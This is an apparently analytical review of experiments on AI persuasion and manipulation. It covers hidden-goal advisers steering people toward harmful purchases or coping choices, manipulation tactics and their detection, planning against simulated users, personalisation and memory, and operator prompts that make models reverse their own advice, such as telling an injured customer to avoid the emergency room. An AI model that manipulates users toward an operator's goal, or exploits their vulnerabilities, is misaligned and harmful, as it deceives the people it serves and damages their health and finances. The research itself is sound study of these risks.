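Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and co-authors trained probes on an open chat model from Meta and used them to read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Altering those estimates inside the network changed the model's answers, which shows that the model was using them. But these were estimates of the user's characteristics, not of the probability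 that the user would accept a particular offer. A more direct test of steering would be to alter a sales assistant's estimate of a customer's patience, keep its sales goal the same, and check whether it switched to a different argument.

The large experiments on people tested how far a model with a goal can move their choices. Trials that vary how much information the model has about each user come closer to the swap test.

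### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sabour and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could move people towards choices that were bad for them. Each of the 233 participants discussed three imaginary situations with an adviser running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

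Each situation had four options, one of which suited the person's stated needs. The three bad financial options were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, a product with more features than needed that exceeded the budget, and a low-priced product with a costly hidden subscription. The bad emotional options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the four options out of ten, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

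The neutral adviser was told to serve the user's interests. The manipulative adviser had a secret target, one of the three bad options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. It was also told to reason about the user's beliefs, wishes, emotions and weaknesses before replying. A third adviser had the same goal and reasoning step, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three saw the user's scores on a short personality test.

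| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row. The gap is large with either pair of figures, at about 26 or 33 percentage points.

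Some of the six in ten people whose shifts were counted as harmful in the table switched from one bad option to another, so not all of them gave up a good choice. The gap between the two advisers also overstates the manipulative adviser's effect, because it includes the good the neutral adviser did by helping people find the best option. A group that rated the options twice without advice would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

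Sabour and colleagues removed brand names so that no participant would start with a favourite. This made the experiment better controlled, but it also left participants with little reason to resist, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. Participants were swayed less often in the emotional situations, where they could draw on their own experience.

### What the list of tactics added

Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not increase the share of people who shifted to a harmful option. Compared with a hidden goal alone, the list produced a larger change in ratings for the financial situations and a smaller change for the emotional ones.

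In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the adviser without the list of tactics had a personality profile and an instruction to think about the user's weaknesses, as well as a hidden objective. Their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to sway people is therefore too strong. No adviser had only a hidden objective, so the experiment can't show how much thinking about the user's weaknesses contributed, although that step is the part most like planning. GPT-4o had probably already learned the tactics from its training text, which would explain why a list of them added so little.

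The adviser with the list used different tactics for different subjects. It appealed to pleasant feelings in 45.8% of its replies about emotional situations and 29.8% of those about purchases, where it more often diverted attention or pressured the user to hurry. A fixed script for each subject would produce the same differences, so this is evidence that the adviser adjusted to the kind of decision, but little evidence that it adjusted to the user.

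Most participants thought the manipulative advisers were helpful. In the financial situations, 86.8% said so about the adviser with only a hidden goal and 78.9% about the one that also had tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional situations, the figures were 86.4%, 75.6% and 87.1%, respectively.

Some participants said, without being asked, that they suspected the adviser of having an ulterior motive. In the financial situations, 13.2% did so after talking to the adviser with a hidden goal, 28.9% after talking to the one that also had tactics, and none after talking to the neutral adviser. If anything, the tactics made the ulterior motive easier to detect. The true share of suspicious participants could be higher, since some may not have mentioned it.

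### Manipulating more often without succeeding more often

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The policy questions included whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked fast but left many users groggy and a gentler one that took over an hour to work.

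A third of the participants turned over cards with written arguments for one side. The others talked to a model with a hidden goal. For half of them, the model had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts, and for the other half, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Because the cards were as one-sided as the models, the experiment measures the effect of conversation beyond the effect of one-sided written arguments.

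The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. The percentages show how many changed sides, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards, and the small differences between the two versions could be due to chance. On health, only the version with tactics beat the cards. The version without tactics was slightly worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

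The health cards may partly explain the health results. They presented arguments as reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The researchers then used another language model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. However, the share of people who changed sides was only about 3 percentage points higher with the instructions. The researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

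This conclusion is well supported for policy, but the researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations, so nobody knows how the rate of manipulation changed in health, where the instruction to manipulate did make a difference. The counts are also rough. They came from a language model whose labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

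People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or tried to make them distrust their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the cause may run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to fear after its other arguments have failed to persuade a stubborn person.

### From opinions to actions

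The Google DeepMind researchers also tested whether participants would act. On policy, about 40% of those who had talked with the manipulating model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. About 15% of the first group and 12% of the second were willing to give up part of a bonus payment, a difference that could be due to chance. On health, neither version of the model clearly increased the share who paid for a trial of a supplement.

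Finance was the exception. People could keep a small bonus or stake it on their own final investment plan, whichever fund that plan favoured. After talking to the manipulating model, 62% staked it, compared with 52% after reading the cards. This shows that the conversation made people readier to act, but not whether it moved their money to the fund the model was promoting.

Changes of mind and actions did not always go together across countries either. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than those in the two Western countries to strengthen their existing view, but more likely to make a commitment afterwards. Of the 24 comparisons between India and a Western country, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that had tested its assistant's effect on customers in Britain would need to test it again in India, just as a forecast of behaviour needs testing in each new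 setting.

### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

The experiments described so far compare a model with a neutral adviser or a set of cards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who are good at changing minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

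The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group had advanced through a tournament that began with 1,154 ordinary people. The table shows how much more each group moved opinion than the control conversation did, and by how much the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, outperformed them.

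| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written instead. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. In the main analysis, even the best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

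In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the model increased it by about 21 pence.

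Most of the model's advantage came from larger gifts. It raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. A pound just received in a survey is also easier to give away than a monthly payment from a bank account, and the canvassers, who normally work by talking, had to type. Within those limits, this is the clearest evidence that a language model can change what people do with their money, and do it better than professionals.

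### Evidence, volume or weakness

Researchers told the models in the political experiments to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. A typical model reply was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. Over a conversation, a model wrote about 1,900 words and made about 37 checkable claims.

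Hackenburg and colleagues then made a model take as long as a debater to reply and write messages of about the same length. It now made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that rating fell only about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

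So the models' advantage came mainly from presenting more evidence, or what looked like evidence, and whether it was true seems to have mattered little. The experiment does not prove that the number of claims is the cause, since the slowed model also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, and a correlation across 13 averages can arise in many ways. The rules also added to the imbalance because, unlike in an ordinary chat, people could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

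Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever their content.

If the second explanation is right, a model can make up for a poor prediction of the user by raising every point that might matter to them. An assistant that doesn't know whether a customer cares about speed or expiry dates can mention both, while a human salesperson with time for only one has to guess. If the third is right, the model is exploiting a weakness, because many doubtful claims would work nearly as well as a good argument. By the definition of manipulation used earlier, a system that selected its messages for that reason would be bypassing people's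 reasoning, even if every sentence looked factual.

The models did not need an accurate forecast for each individual to outperform the debaters. They led on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that the researchers examined, as one would expect from a general approach that works on almost everyone. Knowing about the person might increase the effect.

Most of the effect wore off within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants were offered a new bonus, and any extra giving by people who had talked to the model could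 be explained by chance.

This matters a good deal for elections, where months can pass between a conversation and a vote, but it protects customers much less. Someone who accepts the airline's voucher instead of a refund at the end of a chat has already made the choice, and can't get the refund by changing their mind months later.

### Planning against simulated users

The experiments with people barely examine the role of planning. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) examined it directly, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate both the assistants and the users. Each simulated user had a short personality description and one of eight decisions to make, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. The researchers instructed some of the assistants to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's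 own goals. Some of these assistants made a plan before the conversation began, and the rest replied without planning first.

The table shows how often the simulated users accepted the bad advice. In the shorter conversations the assistant made one recommendation, and in the longer ones it could revise its advice after the user's first response.

| Assistant | One recommendation | Two recommendations |
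|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| With a plan | 14.7% | 35.8% |

Planning made users about seven times as likely to accept the assistant's advice in the short conversations and about six times as likely in the longer ones. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user's goal openly, and users rejected their advice. Assistants with a plan more often began by agreeing, then pointed out the risks of the user's choice and gradually introduced the alternative.

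Pi and colleagues present this as suggestive evidence that planning makes manipulation more effective. But planning helped by the largest factor when the assistant had only one message to send and couldn't be setting up a later one. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from thinking about how to word the message, rather than from planning a sequence. The second turn added more in absolute terms when the assistant had a plan, so looking ahead may have helped too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

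The bigger problem is that no real people were persuaded, because the users were simulated. Each simulated user was a language model continuing a text about a person with certain traits, and "acceptance" means that the model wrote a sentence of agreement, with no real savings or career at risk. Models like these also predict people imperfectly, as the earlier tests of digital twins showed, and further training as assistants tends to make their predictions worse. When related models play both parts, the persuading model may produce arguments that the simulated user is likely to accept but real people are not.

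Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users when instructed to manipulate, about twice the rate with real people. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since the researchers could make them more aggressive when no human would read the replies. But they think the main cause was probably that simulated participants behave differently from real people in conversation.

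Simulation is still useful for finding strategies worth testing, as the learner model was in the two-button game. But Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their adversary on real players, and it worked less well on them than in simulation. The equivalent experiment for planning in conversation would give two versions of an adviser the same hidden goal, let only one of them plan, and randomly assign people to them. The options could be harmless, such as two brands of tea at the same price.

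## What access to the user a system would need

The advisers in those experiments met each person once, talked for a few minutes and in most cases never learned what the person did afterwards. A company's own assistant may have much more access to the user. That access has five parts: information about the user, control over what the user sees, repeated contact, feedback on what the user does, and power to act on the user's behalf.

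### What each part adds

Information about the user lets a system choose between messages before a conversation starts. For example, an airline's assistant might see from a booking record that a customer flies every month and so would probably use a voucher.

An assistant that controls only its own words has to compete with everything else the customer can see. If it also draws up the list of options, it can leave out the refund, and a customer who doesn't know about it won't ask for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past ordinary online advertisements, block them or learn to recognise them, because they are separate from the rest of the page. A recommendation in the middle of a chat reply is not separated from the text around it in this way.

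Repeated contact gives a system more attempts to persuade someone. If each message persuaded 5% of the customers who had held out so far, ten messages would persuade about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). This estimate is optimistic because people who have ignored nine messages are probably harder to persuade. Repetition can also renew an effect before it fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

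A system can use feedback to learn whether an attempt to steer the user worked. A chat assistant receives the user's reply at once but may never receive evidence of whether the user took the medicine or bought the shoes. If it learns only from replies, it will get better at getting users to agree, which may not change what they do.

A system that can act on a user's behalf may not need to persuade them. When someone asks a shopping agent for running shoes under $100, the agent picks the shop and the shoes, and the customer mainly decides whether to object. The agent then only needs to predict which purchases the customer will accept.

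The table compares typical versions of four systems.

| | Anonymous chat | Assistant with memory | Social feed | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What the user types | Past conversations, sometimes connected accounts | Long record of views and likes | Request, budget, often past orders |
| Control | Its own replies | Its own replies | Most of what is on the screen | Which products the user hears about |
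| Repeated contact | None after the chat | Whenever the user returns | Often many times a day | When the user needs something |
| Feedback | Replies | Replies, and later mentions of what happened | Immediate, for every item | Purchases, returns, complaints |
| Power to act | None | Little, unless connected to other services | None | Can spend the user's money |

Unlike a feed, an assistant can explain, argue and answer any objection. But it observes far fewer of the results than a feed, which records thousands of reactions.

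### Trials in which personal information helped

Personal information has caused the most public alarm of the five, especially since Cambridge Analytica. Researchers have run many trials on whether access to it makes a language model more persuasive, and the results conflict.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants, some of whom took part more than once. ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote short advertisements and political appeals, each tailored to a single psychological trait, such as extraversion. Participants took a personality or values test and judged the messages. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

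The last experiment came closest to real targeting. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, so they picked each person's most extreme trait and had ChatGPT write an ad to suit it. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad. That estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from under $10 to over $200. Comparing each person's answers to both ads gave a difference of $58. For a pair of sneakers, tailoring made no clear difference. Nobody spent any money, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can be biased.

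Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans each debate GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had those facts, its odds of winning greater agreement were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without them. When it didn't have the facts, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

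Dividing the odds ratios for the two versions of GPT-4 (1.81/1.22) suggests that the facts raised the odds by about 49%. But only 150 people debated each version, and the P value was 0.04, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds.

### Trials in which it added little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. For some people, GPT-4 had between one and nine correct facts about them, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. For others, it had no facts or incorrect ones.

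Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points out of 100 compared with no message, and generic ones moved it by 6.2. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). Judging from that P value, tailoring probably added at most about 0.9 points to the effect of a generic message, and it may have reduced the effect by as much as about 3.6.

The *Levers* experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for holding it. In the other two, they trained models on this kind of information and nine other facts about each person, including age, education and party. A typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one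 point.

| Trial | Participants | Information about each person | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | One personality trait | $117 for a trip, no clear effect for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine demographic and political facts | −1.4 points, possibly chance |
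| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | 76,977 | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | 0.43 points |

Results from smaller studies are just as mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised larger donations than generic appeals in one study but not in the other.

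### Why the trials disagree

One possible explanation is that the data were weak. Age and party may be poor predictors of which argument will persuade someone, and in Hackenburg and Margetts' trial, messages based on nine facts about a person did no better than messages based on one. Personality may be a better predictor. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that real political ads seemed more persuasive to people whose openness to experience matched the wording of the ad. But in the first *Levers* experiment, the model had the person's own reasons for their opinion, which are about the most relevant information it could have, and the benefit was still less than one point.

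The models may also have used the information badly. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each instead of writing for one person who had them all. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes. All four trials in the table used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might do better. Hackenburg and Margetts later agreed, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that their result does not rule out that AI can make personalised persuasion more effective.

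A third explanation is that people respond to arguments in much the same way. The best evidence is from messages tailored to incorrect facts about the reader, which resemble the swap test in the previous section. On support for NATO, these messages moved opinion by 1.0 point, correctly tailored ones by 5.6 and generic ones by 8.4. So the fit between message and reader mattered, but even well-fitted messages moved opinion less than generic ones, possibly because a message aimed at, say, a retired teacher in Ohio leaves out an argument that works on almost everyone.

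Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared an ad that matched the person's trait with one that didn't, so some of the measured benefit of matching may come from bad matches putting people off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals based on false details consistently did worst.

Indirect evidence also suggests that people respond alike. In their 2026 experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed how much more persuasive the models were than the humans. Only the listener's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue did. But this result compares persuaders, and doesn't show whether different arguments work on different people.

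Message length probably also explains some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Matz and colleagues mostly used short ads. Hackenburg and Margetts used 200-word messages, and the *Levers* conversations lasted seven turns on average. Knowing which argument to pick matters less when there is room to include them all. People also reveal what they care about in a long conversation, so a model can soon tailor its arguments even without a profile. A trial that varied both message length and the information supplied to the model could test this.

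The best estimate of the benefit for long political conversations is therefore about half a point. The benefit may be larger for short commercial messages, but the evidence there is mostly ratings and hypothetical prices. Even half a point can be worth having, since it would mean 50,000 more vouchers for an airline with ten million cancelled bookings.

### What a system can work out from ordinary text

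A system without a profile of the user may be able to build one from what the user writes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and co-authors had language models read the posts of 520 Reddit users and guess attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The test included only attributes that human labellers could establish with reasonable confidence, so many users may have revealed much less.

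Personality is harder to infer. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's traits from their Facebook status updates. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' test scores, so they accounted for about 8% of the differences between people.

Such errors reduce the value of tailoring. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on an extraversion test were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an ad written for extraverts. If a company instead had guesses that correlated at 0.29 with the test scores, and the errors were unrelated to how people respond to ads, a one-standard-deviation difference in its guesses would correspond to a difference of only about $10.

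A sales assistant usually has less need for personality than for plain facts about the purchase, and people often state those outright.

### What assistants remember

An anonymous chat loses these details when it ends, but many assistants now keep them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude let users enter details such as their occupation, interests or values, and also store memories about them. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar feature in Google's Gemini called "personal context", and says assistants can also use data from third-party apps. Connected accounts may matter more than memory, because a mailbox can contain bills, bookings and arguments that the user never meant to discuss with an assistant.

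Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how a chatbot's memory affects its users. They had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a summary of a long survey about the person's life and character.

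In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the week, rated it as more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to follow its advice. Neither memory nor the survey made people feel closer to it. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure drives these changes more than personalisation does. That seems likely, but everyone had five sessions, so the experiment had no comparison group with less contact. About a tenth of participants also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones warming to the chatbot.

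Memory did seem to affect people's behavior somewhat. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a task at the end of the week, people whose chatbot had memory also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they need repeating. If the first result holds up, memory helps a system collect more information as well as keep it.

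The chatbot had no hidden goal, so the experiment shows how trust and disclosure develop rather than how a company could exploit them.

### Trying, observing and adjusting

A system that can see results needs to know less in advance. The *Levers* experiments allow a comparison of the two kinds of access. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This method is a simple version of the explicit planner described in the previous section, because it picks one reply at a time.

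On two open models from Meta, this method added 2.3 points, about five times the average benefit of personalisation. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o thought to be far larger. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. The predictions evidently helped because they let the system compare replies, including ones nobody had sent.

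The advantage over personalisation was much smaller for commercial models, where choosing among replies added only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are too similar to leave much to choose from. So feedback from past users is clearly more useful than a profile for a basic model, but only slightly more useful for one its developer has already trained heavily.

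That feedback came from other people. A system can also learn from the user in front of it, and a simple calculation shows why this can be worth more than a profile. Suppose people differ in how well they respond to a certain kind of argument, and that each reaction the system observes contains four times as much random variation as there is real variation between people. After *n* reactions, the system's average accounts for this share of the real differences:

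*n* / (*n* + 4)

Suppose the random variance in one person's reactions to messages is four times the variance between people in how they typically react. One observed reaction would then account for 20% of the variance between people, and the average of five would account for 56%. A guess at personality with a correlation of 0.29 would account for 8%, and only if personality completely determines the response. The figure of four is invented, and a person's reactions may change as the messages continue, but even if reactions were much noisier, a few of them would soon account for more than the guess does.

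A system can get feedback from the user's body as well as from what they say. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.8 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.3 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

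The difference is large, but the sample is tiny, and the chatbot without the measurements also lacked the instructions to adapt. Those instructions alone could have changed the chatbot's style. The chatbot with the measurements asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of what the heart measurements showed.

### How many users an experiment needs

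Learning by trial and error takes a lot of users when effects are small. Suppose a company randomly shows a message to half its users and records one yes-or-no choice from each. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the message raises the share who say yes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of users it needs in each half is about:

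7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The table gives the total for both halves.

| Share who say yes without the message | Users needed to detect a 1-point rise | Users needed to detect a 5-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 29,500 | about 1,370 |
| 50% | about 78,500 | about 3,120 |

If the starting share is 10%, a company that handles 100,000 of these chats a day could detect a one-percentage-point effect in about seven hours. A small shop with 100 chats a day would need nearly ten months, although it could detect a five-point effect in two weeks. A company can run many of these tests without knowing anything about the people in them.

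Personalising takes more data. The company would need about four times as many users, or 118,000, to detect that a message works one point better on one half of its customers than on the other. It needs more users because it has to estimate two effects, each from half the sample, and compare them. A company would usually do better to find the best message for everyone before it looks for the best message for each group.

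The same arithmetic limits what a system can learn about one person. If each choice were independent of the others, a system would need nearly four years to detect a five-point effect on someone who made one relevant choice a day. A feed that recorded 200 choices a day would need about a week, but it could detect effects only on the small choices it records, such as whether to watch another video.

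### Which access is routine and which is rare

Systems now routinely have information about their users and repeated contact with them. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI every day. Social feeds have long combined repeated contact with control over the screen and immediate feedback. They don't need to persuade anyone in words, and their operators can test changes on far more people than any of the trials above included.

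Chat assistants less often receive information about what a user did after the conversation. An assistant that gives advice about a job offer or a quarrel may have no record of the outcome unless the user comes back and mentions it. Live readings from the user's body are rarer still. Watches and earbuds can collect them, but an assistant would need access to the data during the conversation.

The rarest of the five kinds of access is probably the power to spend a user's money without asking each time. An online retailer that runs its own shopping assistant could already have the other four: its customers' past orders, control over which products they see, regular visits, and a record of every purchase and return. If customers also let the assistant reorder household goods by itself, it could switch them to a more profitable brand of washing powder and track which of them complained.

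## Steering towards goals set by the deploying company

An online retailer can tell its assistant to favour one washing powder over another, or to get customers to take a voucher, by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The retailer's software sends this prompt to the model along with the conversation each time a customer writes. The chat window displays only the conversation, so the customer doesn't see the instruction.

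Jiang and colleagues point out that developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages. One good reason is that no bank would deploy an assistant that a customer could talk into revealing somebody else's balance. But a model that learns to obey "discuss only our flights" learns to obey operators in general, and an order to promote vouchers is much the same kind of instruction. Developers also train models to be honest and helpful, which conflicts with that order when the voucher is a bad deal.

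Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, treat this as a conflict of interest. In one of their cases, a sponsored product costs more than another that is otherwise equal. An online summary of the paper, Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026), reports that most models put the company's interest first and that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive product 83% of the time. Users can sometimes counter this if they think to make the right request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeats Wu and colleagues' test, reports that a request of about thirty words or word pieces defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

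### Reversing a model's own advice

Researchers can measure the effect of an operator's goal only if they know what the model would have recommended without one. Jiang and colleagues asked 15 models to choose between two options in 540 everyday decisions, in areas such as health, travel and insurance. They asked each model each question 20 times. If at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of the clear answers favored the same option, they made the other option the operator's goal. In the airline example, the model recommended the refund all 20 times, so the goal became the voucher.

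The customer's message mentioned one of four situations: anxiety, shortage of money, ignorance of the subject, or having nobody to ask. Each message had a counterpart in which the customer said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The operator's prompt came in five versions. One had no goal. Another stated the goal, and Jiang and colleagues call this version overt even though the customer can't see it. The other three added something to the overt version: an order to hide the goal, a claim that it was company policy, or an incentive of 100 points for success. The incentive version also included an instruction to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

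This produced 619,600 replies. Two other language models labelled them, and their joint labels matched those of two human annotators in 96% of cases where the annotators agreed with each other. The table shows how often replies pushed the operator's option.

| Model | No goal | Overt goal | Goal with incentive | Goal to be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, average | 13.9% | 54.1% | 69.3% | 26.2% |
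| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 49.4% |

A single sentence made the open models about four times as likely to push an option they would normally advise against. The rate rose further under the incentive, but the points may not be the reason, because that prompt also asked the model to consider the customer's fears, much as Sabour and co-authors had asked their advisers to do.

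Some of the replies are alarming. Gemini-3.6-Flash told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite told a waiter who was short of money that the last six days of his antibiotics were mostly an expensive precaution. Few companies would set goals that lead to replies like these, but an assistant that follows such goals will probably follow milder ones.

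### Who gets the hardest push

A model that pushes everyone equally isn't targeting anybody. To isolate targeting, Jiang and colleagues counted the exploitative replies, which used the customer's situation to push the operator's option, and then compared two differences. Suppose a goal raises the share of such replies from 3% to 21% when customers say money is tight, and from 2% to 10% when they say it isn't. The targeting effect is

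(21 − 3) − (10 − 2) = 10 percentage points

The first subtraction in each bracket removes what the model would have written anyway. Subtracting the second bracket removes the extra pressure that comfortable customers also get, such as a remark that they can easily afford the upgrade.

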